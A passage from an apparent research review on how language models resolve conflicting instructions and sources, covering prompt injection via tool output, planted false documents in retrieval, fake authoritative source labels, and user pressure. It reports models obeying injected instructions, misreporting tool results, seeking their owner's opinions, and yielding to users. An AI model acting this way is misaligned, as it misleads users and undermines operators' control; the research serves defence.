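The best of these models are far more reliable than those Geng and colleagues tested, though the two sets of conflicts differ too much for a direct comparison. A good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Grok 4.20 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 when the conflict came from the user, but scored nearly 39 points lower when it came from a tool. Open-weight models were generally weaker, averaging 55.5% on tool output compared with 79.3% for closed models. These results don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

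The type of requirement mattered as well. These are averages over all 32 configurations:

| Requirement | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Format and language of the reply | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Limits on disclosing information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| What it may do with a permitted tool | 91.5% | 76.7% |
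| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Carrying out the user's task | Not tested | 66.6% |

Models were more likely to follow an instruction in tool output if it looked harmless. They resisted instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but instructions to reply in a different language only 45.9% of the time. They also resisted instructions to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4% of the time.

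A high pass rate doesn't prove that the model respected the hierarchy, because a model may refuse to close a stranger's ticket out of caution about that action, whoever asks. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose behaviour that is harmless in isolation, but acknowledge that some of it may overlap with what companies already train models to avoid. The benchmark has no equivalent of the system authority delta, so it measures how often the model follows the higher-ranked source but can't isolate the effect of that source's role.

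### Wording and presentation

Stricter system messages helped on average. In direct conflicts with the user, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Adding a scripted refusal lowered compliance to 85.0%, but to comply, the model then had to both keep the original rule and give the scripted refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1% when the scripted refusal was added. Some of those failures may have been replies that kept the rule but got the refusal wrong.

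Warnings about tool output raised average compliance from 63.4% with no warning to 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. The benefit varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova to only 35.2%.

Models also resisted fewer inserted instructions when these were formatted to look separate from the tool's text and came with a request to put the original task aside. On average, they resisted 64.0% of these, compared with 75.4% of instructions simply appended to the text. Grok 4.20 was again an exception and resisted more of the elaborate instructions than the simple ones.

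A model could pass these tests by refusing to do anything, so McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 replies that had passed the tool-output tests. The model had fully completed the user's task in 79.0% of them and had completed most of it in another 16.8%.

### The effect of language

An instruction's authority should depend on its source and not on its language. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with 13 models and six languages. Their conflicts involved format, a choice between translating a passage and answering questions about it, access codes, and the persona the model should adopt. They measured

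$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without it}}$$

so a model that scores 80% alone and 40% in a conflict has a compliance of 50%.

When the system message was in English and the user message was in Hindi, compliance with the system message averaged 52.4%. When the languages were swapped, it averaged 41.0%. English instructions were generally effective in the system message and hard to override when they were in the user message. The favoured language also varied by model. Qwen3-30B, whose developers emphasise its strength in Chinese, complied most when the system message was in Chinese. GPT-5's compliance stayed above 95% for every language in either position.

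Compliance was also about three points higher when the two instructions were in different languages, and 12 of the 13 models showed this effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps a model distinguish the two sources, much as an extra boundary marker would, but they didn't test this explanation.

Unlike McCauley and colleagues, they found that models had the most trouble putting the system message above the user. Average compliance was 45.2% in that setting, against 60.9% when the user was supposed to outrank tool output. The two studies used different models and different conflicts, and the choice of conflict clearly matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 90% on both of McCauley and colleagues' tests but averaged between 56% and 71% in this study, depending on the language of the higher-ranking instruction. Neither ranking is therefore likely to hold for every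 application.

### More than three levels of authority

System, user and tool are too few categories for some products. A coding assistant may receive rules from a company, a project and an individual developer, all within one message. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang and colleagues attached a numbered priority to each instruction and told models to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflicted. Their 853 tasks had up to 12 levels. In the coding tasks, conflicting instructions might ask for indentation with two spaces, four spaces or tabs.

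The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. A model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass a task, so these figures understate how often models followed individual instructions. Coding tasks had six winning instructions on average, and a model with an independent 90% chance of following each one would pass only 53% of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy itself caused difficulty by increasing the number of levels from 6 to 12 while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed. Accuracy fell by between 6.8 points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The number of conflicts also rose, from none to as many as 11, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the extra levels. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest reasoning setting.

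Models were also sensitive to how the prompt expressed priority. Switching to a format in which a larger number means higher priority lowered the coding scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about eight points each. In that format, Zhang and colleagues then changed each number by up to three while keeping the order the same. This should not have affected the results, but GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of the tasks.

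## When does an instruction override the retrieved facts?

An operator can use a source-priority instruction to tell the model which source to trust when sources conflict, for example the retrieved documents or the model's own stored knowledge. These instructions clearly affect the answer but don't fully control it. In *RAG-Stress*, an instruction to trust the documents made models swap a correct answer for a planted wrong one on roughly 12 more questions in every 100. Even with that instruction, the strongest models usually didn't follow the wrong document. The weakest models often followed it even when instructed to prefer their own knowledge.

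### One edited claim, two instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems: seven models that companies run as online services, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents, which are models trained by trial and error to look things up. They took questions from three public datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and SearchQA. They switched off live search and gave the systems fixed passages, with one claim edited to support a particular wrong answer.

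The prompts differed only in which of two clauses the system message contained. The strict clause instructed the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft clause let the model use the documents but instructed it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

These are the misleading rates (the share of previously correct answers that switched to the planted one) on TriviaQA, with the planted answer near the beginning of the passage.

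| System | Soft | Strict | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6% | 16.1% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 7.9% | 20.4% | 12.5 |
| HY4-Preview | 14.1% | 30.1% | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.2% | 35.0% | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.3% | 41.4% | 17.1 |
| REDSearcher (search agent) | 32.4% | 44.3% | 11.9 |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 40.0% | 51.5% | 11.5 |

The strict clause produced a higher misleading rate in all 135 comparisons (fifteen systems, three positions and three question collections). The average gap was 10.9 points on SearchQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA, with TriviaQA in between. HotpotQA questions often depend on a chain of facts, and the researchers suggest that a false link can make an entire wrong chain look coherent. They didn't test this, and the collections also differ in difficulty and style.

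Averaged over the three positions on TriviaQA, the strict clause raised the rate at which systems were misled from 9.8% to 21.9% for the online models, from 24.5% to 37.0% for the open models and from 37.6% to 48.0% for the search agents. The open models were misled slightly more often under the soft clause than the online models were under the strict one. The comparison is rough because the sets of questions differed, but it suggests that operators worried about bad documents should consider the choice of model as well as the wording. The search agents' high rates might come from training that rewards reliance on retrieved text, but the experiment can't isolate that cause because the agents also differ from the other systems in other ways.

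The result doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording of the clauses. Zhou and colleagues tested two rewordings of each clause on two models, and the gap changed by less than two points. The result also held for all fifteen systems on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. On the English questions, GPT-5.6's misleading rate was 9.8% under the soft clause and 21.4% under the strict one.

### Tomb Raider or Uncharted

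In one question put to Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider*, but the edited passage supported *Uncharted*, another adventure game series.

| Passage | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Give a short answer | Tomb Raider |
| Original | Soft | Tomb Raider |
| Original | Strict | Tomb Raider |
| Edited | Soft | Tomb Raider |
| Edited | Strict | Uncharted |

The error occurred only when the strict clause was paired with the edited passage, not when the passage was correct or the clause was soft. Zhou and colleagues picked this case after seeing the results, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

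The experiment can't show that the strict clause gave the passage more weight inside the network. The two clauses give different instructions, and *Uncharted* is the answer that follows the strict one. The network might represent both answers about equally strongly under either clause and change only which one it outputs. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found both answers represented inside a model even when it output only one.

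The model didn't lose the correct answer either. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever produced *Tomb Raider* without documents was still there. Zhou and colleagues make no claims about attention, the relative weight of memory and documents, or erased knowledge, since a test that records only answers can't settle those questions.

The prompt also demanded a single short answer with no explanation, so a model that detected the conflict was not allowed to mention it. The same strict clause might do less harm in a product that allows a sentence such as "the document names Uncharted, but this looks like an error."

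### Where the claim stands within the passage

The position of the edited sentence within its passage is a separate question from the position of a document in a list of twenty. The table gives the average misleading rates of the fifteen systems under the strict clause.

| Questions | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| HotpotQA | 35.8% | 32.8% | 41.3% |
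| SearchQA | 29.3% | 26.9% | 35.0% |

A wrong claim did the most damage at the end of the passage. Moving it there from the middle added 7 to 8 points, less than the effect of changing the instruction. The three positions ranked the same under the soft clause, but individual models varied. Position made practically no difference to GPT-5.6's strict rates on TriviaQA, which were 20.4%, 20.7% and 19.9%.

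A separate check on 300 questions supports only part of this pattern. In two models under the strict clause, the misleading rate was 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle, and about 7 points higher than at the beginning. The gap between the beginning and the middle was too small to distinguish from chance, as were all the gaps under the soft clause. There is decent evidence that the end of a passage is most influential under a strict instruction, but not much for a U-shaped curve.

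The cause is unknown. The prompt template that Zhou and colleagues published puts the question before the documents, so closeness to the question can't explain the effect, but closeness to the start of the model's answer could.

### More errors copied, no more errors corrected

A strict instruction might still be worthwhile if it helped models correct their own mistakes. The side study tested this with 500 TriviaQA questions on compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It combined both versions of each passage with both clauses and three positions in the document list.

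The researchers divided the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly on its own. For the questions it had answered correctly, they measured how often an edited passage led it to the planted answer. For the rest, they measured how often a correct passage led it to the correct answer.

| | Soft | Strict | Change, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right answer replaced by the planted one* | | | |
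| Llama-3-8B | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| *Wrong answer corrected by a good passage* | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

The strict clause increased harmful replacements in both models, with no detectable gain in corrections. The intervals make a gain of more than about two points unlikely for these models and questions, but a smaller one is possible.

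This may be because the soft clause already allows most of the useful corrections. It tells the model to overrule a document only when the document conflicts with well-known facts. If a model doesn't know who wrote a book, it can't correct the document, so it answers from the same passage under either clause.

Zhou and colleagues also scored all 500 questions together, whether or not the model had originally been right. Under the strict clause, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.4 points with correct passages and 11.8 points with edited ones. Qwen3-8B's fell by 0.4 points with correct passages, which could be chance, and 5.7 points with edited ones. So on these questions, the strict clause would not have helped Llama-3-8B even if every passage had been correct.

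The fifteen-system experiment supports the same conclusion. With unedited passages, switching clauses changed the average accuracy of each group of systems by less than two points on every question collection. But trivia favours the soft clause, since the answers rarely change and models have often seen them in training. These experiments don't show what happens when a model has firmly learned a fact that has since changed.

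### Following the evidence and being right

In May 2024, a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. Pham and Tran point out that both answers were faithful to the pages the system had retrieved, a forum joke and a satirical article. A test that checks only whether the retrieved text supports an answer would have passed both.

A model can also answer correctly without being faithful to the retrieved text. In *RAG-Stress*, a fully obedient model would have given the planted answer nearly every time under the strict clause, unless another passage contradicted it. GPT-5.6 did so on only about a fifth of the eligible TriviaQA questions. It was good at answering trivia but unreliable at reporting what a document contains, and which of these matters depends on what the operator wants.

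If the operator wants correct answers, the best rule depends on how often the documents are right. Pham and Tran score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to answer as 0. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the answer in the documents is correct. The expected score of any fixed rule is then

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi)\, S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are the rule's average scores when the documents are right and when they are wrong. This is a straight line in $\pi$.

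Suppose an assistant scores +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If it always repeats the documents, its expected score is $2\pi - 1$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the documents are right. If it always answers from memory and is right 60% of the time, whatever the documents contain, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

| Documents that are right | Always repeat them | Always use memory |
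|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Repeating the documents is the better rule only when $\pi$ is above 60%. An operator who knows $\pi$ can pick the better rule for each product, while one who uses the same rule for every product will do worse at some values of $\pi$. Pham and Tran prove more generally that the best achievable score is at least as high as any fixed rule's at every value of $\pi$. The proof assumes that only the mix of right and wrong documents varies between products. That could fail if, say, one product's wrong documents are obvious jokes and another's contain subtle errors.

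Their experiments fit the theory. They asked each question once with correct facts in the prompt and once with wrong ones, and scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct answers. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. By these figures, using such a method beats giving no answer only if the facts are right at least about half the time. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided the large negative scores, but scored only 40 and 1 with correct facts.

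Telling a model that it may use its own knowledge often isn't enough to make it do so. Pham and Tran took questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, added wrong facts to the prompt, and allowed the model to use what it knew. Qwen answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%. But Llama was wrong in only 19.9% of these cases, so it mostly declined to answer. The permission seems to have made Llama cautious without restoring its original answer.

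A more direct warning doesn't reliably solve this either. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a prompt that tells models to put the correct answer first and to be sceptical of text that may mislead. Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without documents, and 42.0% with misleading text. The soft clause in *RAG-Stress* probably also reduces the damage from a bad document by an amount that depends on the model.

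### Instructions to ignore sources

Some operators instruct a model to disregard particular sources. In February 2025, X users found that the system message for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user quoted by MacRumors (2025) had found the line in the part of the prompt about search results.

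xAI confirmed it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quoted the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. In another statement, which appears in The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values". By 25 February, according to MacRumors, Grok seemed to be naming Musk and Trump again in answers about who spreads misinformation.

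The instruction's existence is therefore well established, but the size of its effect is not, because the reports contain no controlled comparison of the same questions with and without the line.

The soft clause has the model compare a document with well-known facts, whereas the Grok line excluded documents because of their conclusion, however good their evidence. If ten articles discuss who spreads misinformation and four of them name Musk, an answer based on the other six can report each one accurately and still mislead the reader. Checking the answer against its sources wouldn't reveal the omission, because those sources don't include the four excluded articles.

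In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions on how to treat the news media. Grok had stated that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was accurate, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised changes. xAI then instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI had already instructed Grok two months earlier not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

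Read literally, the July line applies to opinions, not factual reporting. The model has to classify each claim as one or the other, and it can easily treat an unwelcome statistic as a viewpoint.

Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had changed several things, so it is unclear whether the media line was responsible. The company's explanation cited a different instruction, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that this text did not appear in the history of system prompts that xAI had published, so outsiders couldn't have reconstructed the full prompt from the public record.

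*The New York Times* came closest to a proper experiment when it put 41 political questions to Grok under its successive system prompts, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. The 11 July version included an instruction not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". By that date, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

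Those results show that changes to a system message can shift many answers without retraining. They don't show how much of the shift came from the instruction to distrust the media, because the instructions about Grok's tone and independence changed too. The movement to the left suggests that even an operator with full control of the prompt gets side effects.

xAI had a better reason for another exclusion that month. Grok 4, asked for its surname, searched the web because it had none, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI's statement, which Willison reproduces, also described a second problem: when users asked for its opinion, the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said, in order to match them. Willison had found no mention of Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions. A model can evidently favour a source without any instruction to do so.

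xAI added a line telling Grok that, for questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted". Willison linked to the published change. This rule covers a narrow subject on which web pages had already produced a bad answer, and it applies whether those pages flatter Grok or mock it. It has a cost, since an outside researcher may know more about Grok's behaviour than Grok's training data does. Still, a reader can see what xAI excluded and judge the reason.

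### When each instruction makes sense

A strict instruction is reasonable when the operator controls the documents and they are likely to be more current than the model. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked who the UK's prime minister is, with a live news source that names Keir Starmer. A model trained before July 2024 would have learned that it was Rishi Sunak. Under the soft clause, that model might reject the correct document because it conflicts with a "well-known fact". Harbour Travel's fare database is likewise updated far more often than its assistant's model, so a low Petrel Jet fare the model remembers should never override today's price.

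Strictness also suits tasks in which the document defines the correct answer. A lawyer who asks what notice period a contract specifies wants the period in the contract, even if it is unusual or looks like a typo. A model that substitutes the customary period fails the task, although it may have stated a true fact about contracts in general.

The soft instruction works better for open web search, where results include jokes, spam and deliberate falsehoods, and for slow-changing subjects that the model can answer accurately without retrieval. It works poorly for obscure subjects, because the model is less reliable on them without retrieval and the experiments give little reason to expect it to recognise a false document.

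Many products need a model to defer to some sources and weigh others against its training. An assistant for doctors might have a hospital's current drug list and a general web search, and a single clause about "the documents" would treat them alike. The operator can instead state the priority for each source and subject. For example, the instruction could tell the model to follow the drug list on what the hospital stocks and to treat web pages as evidence to compare with what it learned in training. None of the *RAG-Stress* conditions tested such a mixed instruction, so an operator would have to run a conflict test that plants errors in each source separately.

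A model that relies on a document's facts should still not follow orders hidden inside it. If the prompt makes documents the primary source of truth, the model could interpret that as permission to follow those orders. The full *RAG-Stress* prompt therefore included a separate line telling models to treat the passages as evidence, not as instructions that change the task.

An instruction to ignore certain sources is easiest to defend when it selects them by something that bears on reliability, such as age, author or a record of errors on the subject. The operator can then apply the rule before knowing which answer it will favour. The February 2025 Grok instruction is harder to defend because nobody could apply it without first reading a source's conclusions about Musk or Trump.

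## Which claim wins when documents disagree with each other or with the user?

An instruction such as "trust the documents" doesn't help when two documents give different answers. In experiments, models tend to follow the claim that appears more often, even when a government source supports the other one. When a user disputes a document, some small open models give up the correct answer almost every time. Four frontier models gave more weight to an expert or a textbook than to the user's opinion, though the user's opinion alone still changed many of their answers.

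Documents can also differ without contradicting each other. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) sorts sets of retrieved documents into five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, and misinformation. Each type calls for a different response. If one page lists Tessel's fare and another lists its baggage fee, the Harbour Travel assistant should combine them. If two travellers disagree about the legroom, it should report both views. It should pick one page over another only for a reason such as an outdated fare or a scam site.

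### Relevance and the text around a fact

Early research mostly looked at what documents said, not who wrote them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites findings that models prefer the more relevant passage (Chen et al., 2022) and text that agrees with their stored knowledge (Xie et al., 2024). Wan et al. (2024) gave models conflicting documents on contested questions and studied the effects of relevance and style. According to *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), Xie et al. also found that models can accept convincing evidence against what they have learned, but may show confirmation bias when part of the evidence agrees with it. A model's stored knowledge can therefore affect which document it follows when documents disagree.

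A relevant page can still mislead a model if it surrounds the deciding fact with others that fit the wrong answer. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025, revised 2026) tested five small models on medical exam questions, giving them either five textbook passages or five short guides. GPT-5 wrote each guide for a group of similar questions and included background facts, a procedure and common mistakes. The paper calls these guides "instructions", although much of their content is factual.

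In one question, a patient had suspected toxic megacolon, a dangerous swelling of the colon. The right next step was an X-ray, and the wrong options included a CT scan and a colonoscopy. The textbook passages discussed CT scans and endoscopy as well as X-rays, while the guide put the X-ray first and warned against a CT scan or colonoscopy.

Where the passages and the guides both contained the deciding fact, the models corrected 58% of their earlier errors with the passages and 65% with the guides. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the passages misleading on 22% of questions and the guides on 9%. When the text lacked the deciding fact, passages turned about a third of the models' correct answers into wrong ones, and guides about a fifth. This experiment didn't test conflicting claims, and GPT-5 wrote the guides it judged, which may have biased its ratings in their favor.

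### Source labels

Schuster and colleagues tested whether a source's name affects which document a model follows. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The test used 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders, so a model that always chose the first table would show no preference for a source. For a claim $A$, the measure was

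$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with source labels}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without labels})$$

Suppose a model gives claim A a probability of 50% without source labels. If the probability rises to 62% when A is labeled as coming from a government registry and the competing claim as coming from a social media user, the source preference is 12 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Across models, government sources ranked highest, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had a weak effect.

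The researchers had invented every source, so none had a record of accuracy for a model to draw on. The models were responding to names that sounded official. Anyone who can get text into the search results could presumably exploit this by adding an official-sounding name.

A model's stated source preferences do not reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour 195 times. In 139 comparisons the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

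Even a label that should make a claim worthless may not stop a model from following it. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. They found that the effect roughly followed a simple rule:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{hint}}}{1-p_{\text{hint}}} \approx \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \alpha_{\text{source}} + \eta_{\text{question, answer}}$$

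Here $p$ is the answer's probability without the hint, $\alpha$ is the strength of the source, and $\eta$ measures how easily a hint moves the model towards that answer on that question. If $\alpha + \eta = 1$, an answer with a 20% chance rises to 40%, and one with a 50% chance rises to 73%. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had nearly identical effects.

On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time gives no information, and one that is never right should make its suggested answer less likely. When Guo and colleagues told two of the models that a source was right 25% of the time, or never, the suggested answer still became more likely. The models did become less likely to choose an answer when the hint was that it was wrong. Merely naming an answer as someone's choice may therefore increase its probability, by an amount that depends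 on the source's reputation.

### Repetition

A language model can favor a claim that appears twice over one from a more credible source. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government source with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference from adding the extra support (points) |
|---|---|
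| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models preferred it, even if both copies came from the same user. They stayed with the government source when a single table attributed the claim to two named users. The number of copies mattered much more than the number of people who supported the claim. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

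These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so current frontier models may behave differently. Software can easily remove exact copies, but rewritten copies are harder to detect and are common on the web, where many sites rework the same press release.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The documents were either distinct web texts or paraphrases of a single text. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

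| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

On Llama-3.1-70B, distinct texts were more effective than paraphrases when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases became more effective as the number of documents grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it repeatedly.

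The comparison may exaggerate the effect of repetition. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, whereas the distinct texts were paragraphs taken directly from websites. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text written by language models. The paraphrases may also have been clearer.

This experiment also tested documents against the model's stored knowledge rather than against other documents. When Naphade started with one document on each side, adding more documents changed fewer answers. In that setup, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though the reverse was sometimes true of smaller models. The evidence that repetition can decide a conflict between documents therefore comes mainly from Schuster and colleagues' work with identical tables.

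Order had a smaller effect. With one document on each side, models were more likely to keep their initial answer if the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%.

### Detecting a conflict and responding to it

When asked whether documents disagreed, the models Naphade tested detected the conflict about 90% of the time and usually identified which side each document supported. They were much worse at explaining their own answers. Llama-3.1-70B was right on only 26% of questions when naming the document whose removal would most change its answer.

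*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found that, in 16 models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal vectors to tell whether the retrieved documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. But smaller models tended to answer regardless, larger ones refused too often, and neither group handled contradictory documents well. As with conflicts between the system message and the user, an internal signal didn't ensure an appropriate response.

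Schuster and colleagues offered their models a third option, "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice because nothing in the tables could settle the question. When the sources were labeled, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 13%. Only Qwen2.5-14B gave it an average above 50%.

### Dates and superseded rules

An old law or tax rate was correct until a later one replaced it, and it is still the right source for questions about the time when it applied. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the version in force on a given date. They wrote 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025.

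For 116 of the questions, a short preamble confidently stated the wrong version, as might happen if someone pasted an outdated rule into the prompt. The model also received either the official documents behind the correct answer or up to ten clauses from a search. The first two columns of figures below are for questions without a preamble, answered with the official documents.

| Model | One document is enough | Several dated versions | Wrong preamble, official documents | Wrong preamble, search results |
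|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.6% | 75.3% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 64.1% | 14.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.8% | 63.5% | 19.9% | 18.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.6% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 66.4% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.5% | 65.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84.9% | 62.4% | 22.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4% | 59.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
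| GLM-4.6 | 74.0% | 52.2% | 17.2% | 13.9% |

Every model did worse when it had to choose between dated versions, and no model correctly answered more than 28% of the questions that had a wrong preamble. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models follow a confidently stated false premise over the official text.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the table doesn't isolate the preamble's effect, because the columns contain different questions. The scoring was also strict. If the reference answer contained one date, a reply without that date scored zero, even when it rejected the preamble. A misleading rate would have shown how many wrong answers repeated the preamble.

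Position could also have contributed. In the search condition, the official clauses came before the preamble, so the false statement appeared later in the prompt. Reversing the order would show how much this mattered. With 116 questions, the margin of error is about eight points, so most differences between models in the last two columns could be due to chance.

### When the user disputes the evidence

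*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, respond when a user disagrees with an expert report. The report was the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to give that rating for 770 of the claims.

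The prompt contained one of four amounts of evidence:

1. The claim alone.
2. The claim and a description of the evidence for it.
3. The same text plus a description of research gaps and uncertainties.
4. All of this plus the authors' explanation of their confidence.

The researchers combined each amount with four user stances. The user was neutral, stated a belief ("this is Low confidence at best"), questioned the rating ("Are you sure you're not overestimating?") or appealed to authority ("Multiple researchers have told me"). In the last three stances, the user argued for low confidence if the report's confidence was high or very high, and for very high confidence if it was medium or low.

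When the prompt contained only the claim and the user was neutral, Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 50.5%. The next table shows accuracy when the user appealed to authority.

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps | With confidence explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
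| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Without any evidence, the user's remark reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy to nearly zero, and providing the evidence restored much of it. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B yielded to the user more often after receiving the evidence, and more often still after receiving the research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainty lets a model reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. That fits the third column, since a list of unknowns supports a lower rating, but it doesn't explain why Gemma-3-12B's largest loss, about ten points, came from the description of the evidence itself.

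The recovery in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the authors' explanation describes the confidence level the model has to give, often in the same standard terms. Mistral-7B still got 41% of the claims wrong with something close to the answer in its prompt.

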